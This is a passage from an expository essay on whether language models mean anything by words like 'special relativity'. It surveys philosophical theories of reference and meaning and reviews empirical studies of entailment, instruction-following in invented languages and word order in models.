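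Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply this to language models. They imagine Luke, who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which falsely credits him with Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the sentence in a text message, he says something false about Peano, so his word "Peano" refers to Peano. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, it wouldn't be about anyone. Luke has no experience of Peano and no substantial true beliefs about him, but unlike the ants, he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

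A language model could learn the name from the same sentence. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that lack of experience doesn't prevent the model from referring, since Luke has no experience of Peano either. The words in the model's training text have histories that connect them to things, so the text is more than bare form. Whether the model refers depends on whether it belongs to the speech community, which Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to settle.

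### The intention to defer

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reply that a word's history isn't enough to determine what it refers to. They cite Kripke's example of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark. This person got the name from people who used it for the emperor, but uses it for the aardvark. To borrow a word's reference, a speaker has to intend to keep it. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that some such intention may be necessary, but think it must be very undemanding, since children refer to things without being able to explain what a linguistic community is. They leave open whether a language model can have this intention.

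Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a speaker's intention decides which meaning an ambiguous word has, and that a language model has nothing that could do the same, because it encodes the word as the same vector whatever it means. In their main example, Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window" because she thinks she sees an animal. She has said something about an animal, even if everyone else can see that it's a piece of sports equipment. "Relativity" is also ambiguous, since it can stand for Einstein's theories or for the idea that language shapes thought.

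That is true only of the vector the model starts with. Attention then adds information from the earlier words, so the vector for "bat" after "cricket" differs from the one after "cave". Hattiangadi and Schoubye also set a fairly low standard for an intention. Sita doesn't need to think about what she intends, as long as her internal representation of the animal explains why she says "bat". The training method alone can't rule out that a model has something similar, so researchers have to look inside the model to find out.

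Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a community whose language has the grammar of English but completely different meanings. If its texts had the same statistics as ours, a model trained on them would end up with the same parameters as a model trained on ours and write the same sentences. They conclude that models respond to statistics and not to meaning. But externalists accept a similar case for people. Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but isn't H₂O. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets had the same beliefs about "water", but the word referred to a different liquid on each planet. An externalist can say that the two models' sentences likewise mean different things because their words have different histories.

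A base model differs importantly from Burge's patient in how it responds to correction. The patient shows that he defers to experts by accepting his doctor's correction. A base model predicts what people write after a correction, which is sometimes an apology and sometimes an angry denial. Training makes it follow the community's usage, but that includes the usage of people who won't listen to physicists.

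If deference is enough for reference, reference takes very little knowledge. Luke refers to Peano even though the only thing he has heard about him is false. So even if a model's phrase "special relativity" refers to the theory, the model might understand almost nothing about it.

### Inferences from the speed of light

Inferential role semantics requires more. On this theory, an expression gets its meaning from the inferences that lead to and from statements containing it. The word "and" is a simple example. People infer "A and B" from A together with B, and they infer A, or B, from "A and B". Someone who reasons this way has mastered the word and doesn't need to point to any object.

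For "special relativity", many of the inferences start from the postulate that light has the same speed in every inertial frame. Suppose a lamp flashes in the middle of a railway carriage that is passing a platform at 0.6*c*. For a passenger, the light has equally far to go in both directions, so it reaches both ends of the carriage at once. For someone on the platform, the rear wall is moving towards the light and the front wall away from it, while the light itself still travels at *c* both ways. If each wall is a distance *d* from the lamp when it flashes, as measured from the platform, the light takes

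*d*/(*c* + *v*) = *d*/1.6*c* to reach the rear wall, and

*d*/(*c* − *v*) = *d*/0.4*c* to reach the front wall,

which is four times as long. Events that are simultaneous for the passenger are therefore not simultaneous for the person on the platform. If light got a boost from the moving lamp, as a ball thrown on a train does, they would be simultaneous for both.

This inference helps make sense of time dilation. Suppose a spaceship flies at 0.6*c* to a star three light years away. For people on Earth, the trip takes five years and the ship's clock runs slow by a factor of 1.25, so it shows four years on arrival. But the crew can equally well treat themselves as at rest and the Earth as moving. For them, the clock on Earth is the slow one, and it shows only 3.2 years when they arrive. The two accounts are consistent because the crew and the people on Earth disagree about which moment on Earth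 is simultaneous with the arrival.

A physicist can follow these connections in either direction. The editor knows a few others, such as that special relativity is a theory, that Einstein proposed it and that it concerns space and time. On an inferential theory, the editor therefore understands only part of the phrase's meaning.

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, defend a version of this theory that they call conceptual role theory. They point out that "perpetual motion machine" means something although no such machine could exist. They also argue that a postage stamp could be made of glass, be larger than a house or exist only online. People would still call it a stamp if they paid for it to get a letter delivered, so the word seems to get its meaning from its relations to "payment", "letter" and "delivery". Similarly, in physics, *f* =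 *ma* relates force, mass and acceleration without exactly defining any of them.

Piantadosi and Hill think that text can reveal these relations because people's concepts produced the text. They compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the Moon's movements. They also cite a mathematical result that, under some conditions, measurements of a single quantity over time are enough to reconstruct the geometry of a system with many dimensions. This shows that a learner can sometimes recover much more than its data seem to contain, but it doesn't show that text about relativity meets those conditions.

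Piantadosi and Hill treat whether a given model has captured a word's role as an empirical question. They think that success on tasks such as answering questions and extending stories already supports a partial yes. GPT-4 could decode ciphers only with familiar shifts, which is a reason for caution because a model can succeed on common cases without having the general method. Piantadosi and Hill don't say that models have human concepts, and they treat reference as one optional part of a word's role. On their view, the octopus lacks the part of the role of "coconut" that would let it find one, but it may have other parts.

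### Features and neighbours

Anyone who defines meaning by inferences has to say which inferences determine it. If they all do, the editor and the physicist mean different things by "special relativity", and the physicist's meaning changes whenever she works out a new consequence. If only some do, the definition needs a principled way to select them, and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued in 1951 that no one had found a non-circular one.

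Holists about meaning think a word's meaning depends on its relations to many or all of the other words in the language. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, asks whether the way language models represent words fits this view, without assuming that their way is the right one. Models place words with similar meanings close together in a space of many dimensions, so a word's position relative to the others seems to carry its meaning.

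Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that holists can't say when two people's meanings are similar, because two words may be close in one space and far apart in another. Grindrod and his colleagues answer that two spaces represent a word similarly to the extent that the same words are closest to it in both. On this account, the editor and the physicist could mean nearly the same thing by "relativity" without agreeing on every inference.

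Findings about models' internal features seem to challenge the holistic view. Researchers use a second network, a sparse auto-encoder, to reconstruct a model's internal activity from a few active features out of thousands or millions. Many of these features seem to stand for recognisable things such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Perhaps "king" then gets its meaning from features such as *masculine* and *royal*, rather than from being close to "queen".

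Grindrod gives several reasons to doubt this. The ability to rebuild something from parts doesn't show that the parts have meanings. If someone printed each English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten strips, they could reuse many strips to make other words, but the strips wouldn't be units of meaning. The features don't look much like basic meanings either. For "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*, the strongest of the four main features stood for "grow" and its other forms, so it explained the word in terms of itself. One set of auto-encoders had up to 34 million features, far more than English has words. Larger auto-encoders also tend to learn a single feature for *blue square* where smaller ones learn separate features for *blue* and *square*.

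Grindrod concludes that features are also members of the network of neighbours, on a par with words. This works only if features are countable, because a network needs separate points and the space has infinitely many directions between any two. Here he relies on the intuition that no meaning lies halfway between *salt* and *air conditioning systems*.

His argument defends holism against one objection, but closeness in meaning isn't the same as inference. "Slow" and "fast" are likely to be close neighbours because people use them in similar sentences, yet replacing "slow" with "fast" in "moving clocks run slow" makes a true sentence false. A model whose spaces had all the right neighbours could still lack the inferences that Piantadosi and Hill's theory requires.

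### Lewis on theoretical terms

Scientists often introduce a new word together with the theory that uses it. In *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970), David Lewis proposed a way to define such words without first pointing to anything they stand for.

1. State the whole theory as one long sentence. It contains new terms, which the theory introduces, and old terms, which people already understood.
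2. Replace each new term with a variable.
3. Let the new terms name the things that make the resulting statement true, provided that exactly one set of things does.

"Proper time" is the time that a moving clock records. One small part of relativity is the claim that when a clock moves at speed *v* for a time *t*, the proper time along its path is *t*√(1 − *v*²/*c*²). For example, a clock that moves at 0.6*c* for five years records four years of proper time. Replacing the term "proper time" with a variable gives the claim that there is a quantity *x* which clocks record along their paths and which equals *t*√(1 − *v*²/*c*²) in such cases. "Proper time" then names the quantity that fits this description, and would name nothing if no quantity did.

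"Special relativity" names the theory rather than something the theory describes, so Lewis's method applies to it indirectly. Once "proper time" and the other new terms have their meanings, the phrase names the theory that the long sentence states.

A model trained on textbooks has plenty of evidence about where "proper time" fits into relativity. But the definition also uses "clock" and "speed", and Lewis assumes that people already understand these old terms, as the editor does. For a text-only model, the old terms raise the same problem as the new ones. If someone defined them in the same way, by their places in an enormous theory that includes everything people write about clocks, trains and other ordinary things, there would be no old terms left.

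### Newman's objection

In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), the mathematician Max Newman had already shown why this is a problem. Bertrand Russell held that we know only the structure of the physical world, that is, how things are related but not what the things or the relations are. Newman objected that we can learn almost nothing from structure alone except how many things there are.

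Here is a small example. A text in an unknown language contains three names and one verb:

- A zims B.
- B zims C.
- A zims C.
- No other zimming takes place among them.

Its author meant that clock A runs slower than clock B, and so on. But A could be a spoon, B a cat and C the Moon, and "zims" could stand for the relation that holds between the spoon and the cat, the cat and the Moon, the spoon and the Moon, and nothing else. Every line of the text would then be true. We can assign the three names to these objects in six ways, and define a relation that works for each. With only two objects, two names would have to refer to the same one, and the relation would hold in a case the text rules out. For a reader who understands none of the words, the text therefore establishes only that there are at least three things.

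The same trick works for any consistent text, however long. *Is Structure Not Enough* explains that if there are enough objects, it follows from logic alone that some system of relations among them has the required structure, so we only need to observe how many objects there are. *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013) applies this reasoning to theories whose theoretical terms have been replaced by variables, as in Lewis's second step. Roughly, such a theory is true whenever it gets the observable facts right and enough other things exist.

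This limits what a text-only learner can get from even a very large library. More text specifies a richer structure, but without further restriction that structure still fits a world of spoons and cats, if there are enough of them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye use a similar argument against the inferential theory of "and". The same table of ones and zeros can describe true and false sentences or switches on an electrical panel, so following the pattern isn't enough to mean *and*.

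The obvious reply is that zimming between spoons and cats is only an arbitrary list, not a real relation. Lewis himself later argued that words tend to refer to natural properties and relations, such as mass or being slower than something. If only natural relations count, perhaps very few systems besides clocks, trains and light have the structure that physics texts describe. This reply seems plausible, but it adds a condition that isn't part of the structure, and its defenders have to explain why words satisfy it.

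In *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, Lutz (2017) distinguishes two ways to read Russell. On the first, we know only that some relations or other make our theory true, which tells us little more than how many objects there are. On the second, we know the structure of the actual relations between objects, which is far from trivial even though it leaves the objects unidentified. Similarly, a railway map with the station names removed still shows how many changes a journey takes. But to use it this way, we have to take it as a map of a particular railway, and by Newman's argument the pattern of lines can't establish which one.

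People would face the same objection if their words got their meaning only from relations to other words. But most words are also connected to the world in other ways, and some inferential theorists include perception and action in a word's role. Externalists would point to the word's history, which a text-only model may share. The objection matters less for mathematics, since text itself contains examples of number and order.

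### Representation by function

Some philosophers look for the missing connection in how a system came to have its internal states. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, argues that a state represents something if it meets two conditions:

1. It carries information about that thing, because it is linked to it by causes.
2. Evolution, learning or training selected it because it carries that information.

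Smoke carries information about fire, but it can't be mistaken, so carrying information isn't enough to make something a representation. Selection provides a standard for what counts as a mistake. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because pumping blood helped earlier animals survive, so a heart that stops pumping is failing to perform its function. Certain brain cells similarly have the function of detecting edges, and they misrepresent the scene when an optical illusion activates them and there is no edge.

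Language models can meet the first condition indirectly. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because of what others have said and written. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard a model as another link in this chain of communication. The second condition is harder to meet because training selects a base model's states for predicting tokens. If a careless student wrongly writes that a clock at 0.28*c* runs slow by a factor of 1.25, a model that predicts "1.25" has predicted the text correctly. It has failed only if its states also have the function of representing clocks.

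Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that post-training can supply that function. Suppose judges choose the more accurate of two answers and a training program makes the chosen answers more likely. Training then preserves internal states because they help produce true statements about the world. The model doesn't have to be right every time, because a representation can be false.

A difficulty is that judges reward answers they believe. If most of them thought the factor was 1.25, training would favour states that track the judges' opinion rather than the clock's actual behaviour. For well-established physics, the judges' opinion and the facts mostly agree, so it is hard to tell which of them a state has the function of tracking.

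Grindrod has objected elsewhere that post-training is a relatively marginal step, so it would be odd if it determined whether a model represents the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that they aren't trying to explain why models are impressive, since even a simple animal can have states that represent things and a very capable system might have none.

Coelho Mollo and Millière make a more tentative case for base models. If keeping track of a situation takes fewer resources than memorising its many descriptions, as the compression argument suggests, training could select internal states because they carry information about the situation. They think this most plausible in narrow domains with strict rules, such as board games. Special relativity also has strict rules, but text about it is only a tiny part of what a base model must predict.

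An odd consequence of their theory is that a randomly initialised model with exactly the same parameters as a trained one would write the same answers, but its states would represent nothing because training hadn't selected them for anything. Adding a camera wouldn't necessarily help either, since what a state represents depends on what training selects it for. In a later post with the same title, Coelho Mollo and Millière add that a model's representations may be "alien", tracking features of the world that don't match human concepts. A state that helped to predict physics texts might then represent something other than what people call time dilation.

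Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that only a direct connection to things in the world is relevant, but holds that the vector grounding problem remains unsolved. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves say that representation isn't enough for understanding, since brain cells that represent edges don't understand them.

### Meaning as use

Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that for a large class of cases, the meaning of a word is its use in the language. On this view, someone knows what "special relativity" means if they can use it as other people do, and we don't need to look for an object or a mental state behind the phrase.

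In *Large language models have learned to use language*, Lupyan (2025) applies this standard to models, though he mainly criticises linguists who test whether a model can draw the tree structure of a sentence. He points out that his five-year-old can't draw one either but is a highly competent user of language. "What counts is use!" he writes, and he cites a study in which language models passed the Turing test. He compares sceptics to people who learn that bears have discovered fire and insist it can't be real fire.

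Lupyan doesn't credit all models equally. He calls base models "lousy conversationalists" despite their enormous knowledge of language and the world. In his group's preliminary tests, they could produce an implausible sentence such as "A cat barks at the dog", but struggled to produce a truly meaningless one on request. In a separate informal experiment, GPT-5 produced meaningless sentences as well as adults did. The ability seems to appear after even a little post-training, including on data with no examples of the task. This is evidence that post-training brings out something the base model had already learned, but it also means the case for use rests mainly on post-trained models.

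How far a use theory of meaning supports the view that a model understands the phrase depends on what counts as use. In one of Wittgenstein's examples, a builder calls out "slab" and an assistant brings one, so the word is used in the work, not just in conversation. Lupyan also says people use language to do things, such as work together or persuade each other. Physicists use "special relativity" when they teach and design experiments. Engineers need the theory for satellite navigation, because a satellite's speed makes its clock lose about seven millionths of a second a day. A base model can write what any of these people would write, but it isn't trying to teach anyone or correct a clock. A chat assistant that helps an engineer with the correction comes much closer to using the phrase as they do.

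If use includes only the text a system produces, Block's lookup table also uses the phrase correctly. Someone who accepts this can say that a good enough predictor knows what the phrase means, but they have then defined knowing the meaning as continuing text well.

### The theories compared

The table applies each theory to a base model and to the newspaper editor, who has never studied physics.

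| Theory | What it takes to mean something by "special relativity" | Base model | Layperson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference by deference | Belonging to a community whose use of the phrase goes back to the theory, and perhaps intending to follow that use | Yes if the history is enough; doubtful if it takes an intention | Yes |
| Inferential role | Drawing the inferences that connect the phrase to light, simultaneity and moving clocks | Partly, and perhaps more fully than the layperson | Only a few of the inferences |
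| Lewis on theoretical terms | Knowing the theory that defines its new terms, and already understanding the old ones | Perhaps the theory, but the old terms need more than structure | The old terms, but little of the theory |
| Function | Having internal states that learning selected because they carry information about what the theory describes | Possible, but the case is stronger after post-training | Probably, through what others have said and written |
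| Use | Using the phrase as other people do | Yes for writing text; mostly no for teaching, experiments and engineering | Yes in ordinary conversation, but not in physics |

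## Whether relations of meaning can be recovered from text

On an inferential theory, a system that means something by "special relativity" has to know which statements follow from which. Newman's objection doesn't rule out learning this from text, because one statement can follow from another whatever the words stand for. For example, "A zims B" implies "something zims B", whatever "zims" means and whether A is a clock or a spoon. So if text contains evidence of how sentences are related in meaning, a text-only system might learn those relations without knowing what the sentences are about.

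The linguist Zellig Harris argued in 1954 that relations of meaning can be recovered from text, because differences in meaning go with differences in where words occur. This idea is now known as the distributional hypothesis. "Clock" and "wristwatch" occur in many of the same sentences, while "clock" and "justice" share few. This evidence is coarse for single words, since it hardly separates opposites such as "slow" and "fast". But Harris thought linguists could also study which sentences occur together, and these patterns may reveal more.

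Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, give the example of someone who has just said "I have two cats". "I don't have a cat" would contradict this. "I have a cat" would be true, but the listener already knows it. "One is orange" would be a natural next sentence. This fits the philosopher Paul Grice's description of speakers as trying to be truthful and informative, and to say no more than they need to. If writers do the same, a model that predicts text well should give low probabilities to the contradictory and redundant sentences. Knowing which sentences contradict or entail each other would help it do this for sentences it has never seen.

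The computer scientist William Merrill has led three studies of how far relations of meaning can be recovered from text. The first two are mathematical, and the third tests real language models.

### When assertions are enough

Some text, such as unit tests and worked physics exercises, states relations of meaning outright. Bender and Koller doubted that a learner could learn meaning from such statements. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, turned this doubt into a mathematical question.

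They gave their imaginary learner more help than any real text would. It can check whether any two expressions have the same value in any surrounding text, and the answer is always true. After finitely many checks, it must assign each expression a representation. A second program, which can't make these checks, must then determine from two representations and the surrounding text whether the expressions have the same value. It must be right in every context where both expressions make sense.

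The learner can succeed if each expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as in simple arithmetic. For each expression, it goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, checks whether each one equals the expression, and stores the position of the first that does. The search always ends, because every expression equals itself. "5/4" and "1.25" get the same position, so the second program can tell that they are equal. The learner can therefore sort expressions by value without knowing what a number is.

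If values can change with the context, success is no longer guaranteed. The proof uses programs that compare a number *n* with a secret number *M*, which may be infinite. In a physical version, a learner doesn't know whether the universe has a top speed. It asks whether various speeds, up to 250,000 kilometres per second, are below the limit, and the answer is always yes. The answers would be the same in a universe with a limit of 300,000 and in one with no limit, so the learner ends up with the same representations for both. But 400,000 is above the limit in the first universe and allowed in the second, so the learner must be wrong about one of them. Asking about higher speeds doesn't solve the problem in general, because the limit could always be higher still.

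People have this limit too, since nobody can establish with a finite number of measurements that there is no top speed. The theorem is also strict, because it requires the learner to make no errors across infinitely many contexts. Merrill and colleagues point out that if *n* has a maximum, the learner can find *M* by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 questions for a maximum of a million. They don't claim to have proved anything about natural languages, but they expect these to be harder, partly because the meaning of an English sentence can depend on facts outside the text. Their result refutes the idea that true assertions are always enough to learn meaning, but a model might still learn from textbooks nearly all the equations physicists use.

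### Deriving a test for entailment

Ordinary text doesn't answer questions on request. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, therefore asked what someone could learn from the probabilities of texts alone. They made four main assumptions:

1. Texts come from many authors, who have different beliefs about the world.
2. An author chooses each sentence by weighing the information it gives the reader against its cost, such as its length.
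3. Readers take in everything, so a sentence that already follows from the text gives them no information.
4. The language model is ideal: its probabilities exactly match how often authors write each text.

Let *xy* stand for sentence *x* followed by sentence *y*, and let $ mark the end of a text. An author who has written *x* goes on to write *y* with a probability proportional to

exp(information in *y* given *x* − cost of *y*).

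Now suppose that *x* entails *y*. After *x*, *y* gives no information, so its probability is proportional to exp(−cost of *y*). Ending the text gives no information either, so the probability of $ is proportional to exp(−cost of $). Dividing one by the other removes the constant of proportionality and leaves a ratio that is the same for every author who would write *x*. Taking logarithms gives

log *p*(*xy*) − log *p*(*x*$) = cost of $ − cost of *y*.

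Nobody can look up these costs. But an author who repeats *y* straight after *y* also gives no information, so by the same reasoning

log *p*(*yy*) − log *p*(*y*$) = cost of $ − cost of *y*.

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes the costs:

log *p*(*xy*) − log *p*(*x*$) − log *p*(*yy*) + log *p*(*y*$) = 0.

A score near zero therefore signals entailment, because it means that *y* is as redundant after *x* as after itself. If *x* doesn't entail *y*, then *y* is informative when the author believes it, which usually makes *xy* more common and the score positive. But authors who think *y* is false won't write it, which makes *xy* less common. In an erratum, the researchers note that the test can give a false positive when *y* nearly contradicts *x*, because the two effects can then cancel out.

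As an example, let *x* be "The probe flies at half the speed of light" and *y* be "The probe flies slower than light". Here are some invented frequencies.

| Text | Occurrences per million texts (invented) |
|---|---|
| *x*, then the end | 200 |
| *x*, then *y* | 2 |
| *x*, then *x* | 2 |
| *y*, then the end | 500 |
| *y*, then *y* | 5 |
| *y*, then *x* | 50 |

With *x* first, the score is ln(2/200) − ln(5/500) = −4.61 + 4.61 = 0, so the test correctly indicates that *x* entails *y*. With *y* first, the score is ln(50/500) − ln(2/200) ≈ 2.30, so the test correctly indicates that *y* does not entail *x*, since a probe that is slower than light needn't be flying at half the speed of light. The test gets the direction of the entailment right using only how often each text occurs.

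Counting occurrences in real text would work only for very short sentences. Merrill and colleagues estimate that it would require about 10¹⁰ training sentences for four-word sentences, roughly as many as GPT-3 had, and about 10¹⁷ for ten-word sentences. A language model can estimate probabilities for sentences it has never seen, but the researchers doubted that existing neural models would do it well enough. People almost never write the same sentence twice in a row, so training does little to improve a model's estimate of *p*(*yy*), the probability of a sentence *y* followed by itself.

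The test worked better than chance in an artificial language with three possible states of the world and seven utterances. A simulated author who met the test's assumptions wrote up to ten million texts, and a trigram model, which predicts each utterance from the previous two, supplied the probabilities. On average, entailed pairs scored much closer to zero than other pairs.

Real authors are more complicated than simulated ones, but Merrill and colleagues also proved that a formula for entailment exists for any author whose writing depends even minimally on meaning. The proof doesn't provide the formula, and there may be no practical way to compute it.

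### Real models reverse the sign

Two years later, Merrill and colleagues applied the test to 12 models with between 117 million and 70 billion parameters, from the GPT-2, OPT, Llama 1, Vicuna, Llama 2 and Llama 2 Chat families. Eight were base models, so the results bear directly on next-word prediction. The researchers used four general datasets (RTE, MNLI, WaNLI and ANLI), with nearly 600,000 sentence pairs labelled by people. They made five smaller sets, each for one kind of entailment, such as from "all" to "some".

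The researchers measured how often a randomly chosen entailed pair scored higher than a randomly chosen pair without entailment, which would happen 50 per cent of the time by guessing. On the general datasets, the scores distinguished the two kinds of pair well above chance and better than sentence length alone did, though far from perfectly. Models that predicted ordinary web text better also tended to distinguish the pairs better. In a 12-billion-parameter model that the researchers followed through training, performance on three of the datasets rose sharply after about a billion tokens.

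But the models gave entailed pairs higher scores than unrelated ones, the opposite of what the theory predicts. They treated a sentence that already followed from the previous one as a more likely continuation. This was still true when the researchers left out contradictions. Results for the smaller sets were mixed. The reversed test, which takes higher scores as a sign of entailment, worked better for "all" and "some" and for passive sentences, while the original test worked better for "and" and "or" and mostly for numbers.

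Entailed sentences often repeat words from the sentence before them, and the passive sentences help check whether the models were just responding to this overlap. "Olivia saw Mia" entails "Mia was seen" but not "Olivia was seen", and each of these repeats one name. Shared words can't explain a preference for "Mia was seen", although a model might favour "Mia" because it was the last name mentioned.

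To find out why the sign was reversed, the researchers took runs of six sentences from books, Wikipedia, news, reviews and an online question-and-answer site, and used two classifiers and a manual check to find cases where the first five entailed the sixth. They found such cases in at least about 1 sentence in 1,000, with measured rates ranging from 0.24 per cent on Wikipedia to 1.88 per cent in one news collection. An author who fitted the theory would almost never write such a redundant sentence. If another sentence of the same length could convey 10 nats of information, the author would choose the redundant one at most once for every *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000, times they chose the informative one.

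About 44 per cent of the entailed sentences were repetitions, and 36 per cent were summaries or conclusions. One reviewer complained at length about watery oysters and then added that they were "fairly disappointed in the oysters". Physics textbooks probably depart even further from the theory, because a derivation consists largely of sentences that follow from earlier ones. After stating the two postulates of relativity, a textbook includes the claim that moving clocks run slow precisely because it follows from them.

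Merrill and colleagues tried two ways to repair the theory. In the first, authors repeat themselves in case the reader missed something. If this were the cause, stating *x* several times before *y* should have restored the original sign, but it didn't. In the second, an explanation makes its conclusion easier to process, so the conclusion takes less effort to write. That could reverse the sign, but it doesn't yet explain why "and" and "or" behave differently. The researchers also accept that the models may simply misestimate some probabilities.

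The evidence from real models is weaker than a successful prediction would have been, because the theory's method for reading entailment from the probabilities was backwards on most of the data. The researchers needed labelled examples to discover this. Still, next-word prediction had made these models' probabilities sensitive to whether one sentence follows from another.

### Other traces of meaning

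"No clock stopped" entails "No wristwatch stopped", but "A clock stopped" doesn't entail "A wristwatch stopped". English allows "any" in sentences of the first kind, such as "No clock showed any delay", but not in sentences of the second kind, such as "A clock showed any delay". *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) reports that the information models use to judge where words like "any" can go overlaps significantly with the information that distinguishes the two kinds of sentence. The models may have learned something about entailment because it helps them predict a common word.

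*When Context Misleads* (2026) examines "again", which implies that something has happened before. In models trained only on Dutch, the surprisal of the noun after "again a" was lowest when the context fully matched it and highest when it didn't match at all. This result would be expected from a model that takes account of what "again" implies, but also from one that favours nouns it has recently seen.

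*The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) gives a more direct comparison with word counts. Its models received tokens for things in a child's surroundings as well as the words people spoke to the child. Early in training, how much a thing's token helped a transformer predict the matching word depended on how often the two had occurred together. Later improvements no longer followed these counts, so the transformer had learned something beyond them. But it also learned from the tokens for the child's surroundings, so this isn't evidence about text alone.

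### Instructions for invented languages

A harder test is to make familiar word patterns lead to the wrong answer. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described invented languages to models in English and asked them to write in these languages without examples. They were testing a strong version of the "stochastic parrot" view, which holds that surface patterns, such as the co-occurrence of tokens, ultimately explain everything a model does. They used GPT-4o, Qwen3 with and without step-by-step reasoning, OLMo 2, and Llama 3 70B, the only base model. Each model produced 50 outputs per task.

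In the first set of tasks, models wrote an ordinary story, an ordinary story after seeing a list of letter pairs that are rare in English, or a story in a new language built from those pairs. If models just echoed the prompt, the second and third stories should have contained the rare pairs about equally often. The table gives the median share of rare pairs. For the first three models, the researchers had removed any text around the stories.

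| Model | Ordinary story | Ordinary story, list in prompt | Story in the new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 57% |
| OLMo 2 | 0% | 0.6% | 71% |
| Qwen3 with reasoning | 0% | 2.1% | 63% |
| Qwen3 without reasoning | 0% | 4.2% | 40% |
| Llama 3 70B (base) | 0% | 0% | 0.04% |

In the second set, models had to add an irrelevant verb after each verb and mark the added one with "-qw", so that "the clock slowed" might become "the clock slowed sang-qw". When the instructions also said that the added verb should be unrelated in meaning, all the models chose verbs that were less similar to the originals. Nearby verbs in English tend to be related, so the models were going against a strong pattern in their training text.

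In the third set, the models translated between invented systems. In one task, "-qw" marked the past in the first language and the future in the second, so copying the ending would change the tense. All the models came closer to the right answers than random strings did, but a model could do this by copying pieces of the prompt. A second translation task ruled out copying, because its answers used digits and punctuation that didn't appear in the prompt. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Qwen3 with reasoning had a median score of 0.65, GPT-4o scored 0.06, and OLMo and Llama scored 0. Qwen3 sometimes gave exactly the right answer.

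The models are unlikely to have memorised the answers. Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight large collections of training text for 19 strings from their prompts and answers, and found only one of them, in unrelated contexts. When they used the infini-gram program to predict the start of the translations, it found a correct token for only one of 12 versions of the prompts.

This is good evidence that some models can use the content of an instruction even when familiar patterns favour a different output. Searle's man could follow his rulebook only because he understood the English it was written in, and these models also had to use rules written in English. But Zimmerman and colleagues studied the models' outputs, not their internal workings, and they explicitly don't claim to have shown reasoning or humanlike understanding.

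The study also shows little about next-word prediction. All the successful models had been post-trained, and the base model's stories in the new language contained hardly more rare pairs than its ordinary stories. Zimmerman and colleagues therefore have thin evidence for their claim that the strong parrot view fails even for base models. But Llama's poor results don't show that it lacked the relevant knowledge, since base models often don't follow instructions.

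### Who did what to whom

Changing word order is another way to separate meaning from the choice of words. "Light outruns the ship" and "the ship outruns light" contain the same words, but the first is true of any ship and the second contradicts relativity. In *When word order matters* (*eLife*, 2025), Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki compared how brains and models represent such differences.

The researchers wrote 108 sentences, including "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director" and versions in which the people and things swapped roles. Thirty people read the sentences in a brain scanner. For every pair of sentences, they measured how similar the patterns of brain activity were and how similar the models' representations were, then calculated how well the two sets of similarities agreed. They repeated the comparison with similarity ratings from 502 other people. These are the correlations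 for the 918 pairs in which the sentences shared most of their words.

| Representation | Correlation with brain activity | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the word vectors, ignoring order | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Average result for five transformers | −0.045 | 0.639 |
| Graph of how the parts of the sentence relate | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Separate word vectors for each role, such as agent or location | 0.070 | 0.698 |

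The transformers did better than the model that ignored word order, but they treated sentences with swapped roles as too similar. The representations that marked roles explicitly matched the brain data better. Fodor and colleagues conclude that transformers don't combine words and structure into a sentence's meaning the way the brain does.

This conclusion applies only to the single vector that each of the five transformers produced for a sentence. A model may use information about roles without making it prominent in that vector. Fodor and colleagues say their results don't show that transformers fail to represent roles. When they asked GPT-4 directly to rate how similar the sentences were, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.838, higher than any method in the table. They had also used GPT-4 to label the roles for the representation that best matched the brain.

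The brain data also have problems, since all the correlations with brain activity were weak and even people's own similarity ratings had a correlation close to zero with it. The study is fairly good evidence that these vectors differ from brain activity, but a system needn't work like a brain to distinguish who did what to whom.

### From information to grasp

Text, then, contains information about relations of meaning, and training on text makes models' probabilities depend on some of these relations. This is a weaker claim than that a model grasps what the sentences mean. For example, the researchers could extract entailments to some extent from the probabilities of the trigram model for the artificial language, although it stored only how often each utterance followed the previous two. The researchers chose four probabilities and combined them, and nothing in the model did anything similar.

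To grasp that "half the speed of light" entails "slower than light", a model would at least have to use the entailment. If it has read that a probe flies at half the speed of light, it should not write several paragraphs later that the probe overtook a flash of light. The experiments with invented languages come closer to testing this, because the models had to act on the instructions. But most of the entailments in these studies take a single step, while deriving a time-dilation factor of 1.25 from the two postulates takes several.

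## Whether a good predictor models what the text describes

A model that keeps track of the situation in the story can avoid writing that the probe overtook the light. Suppose a ship leaves Earth at 0.6*c* for a star three light years away, turns round at once and comes back at the same speed. When it lands, ten years have passed on Earth and eight on board. A reader who has followed the trip can predict the number after "the captain had aged" and that her twin on Earth is now older than she is.

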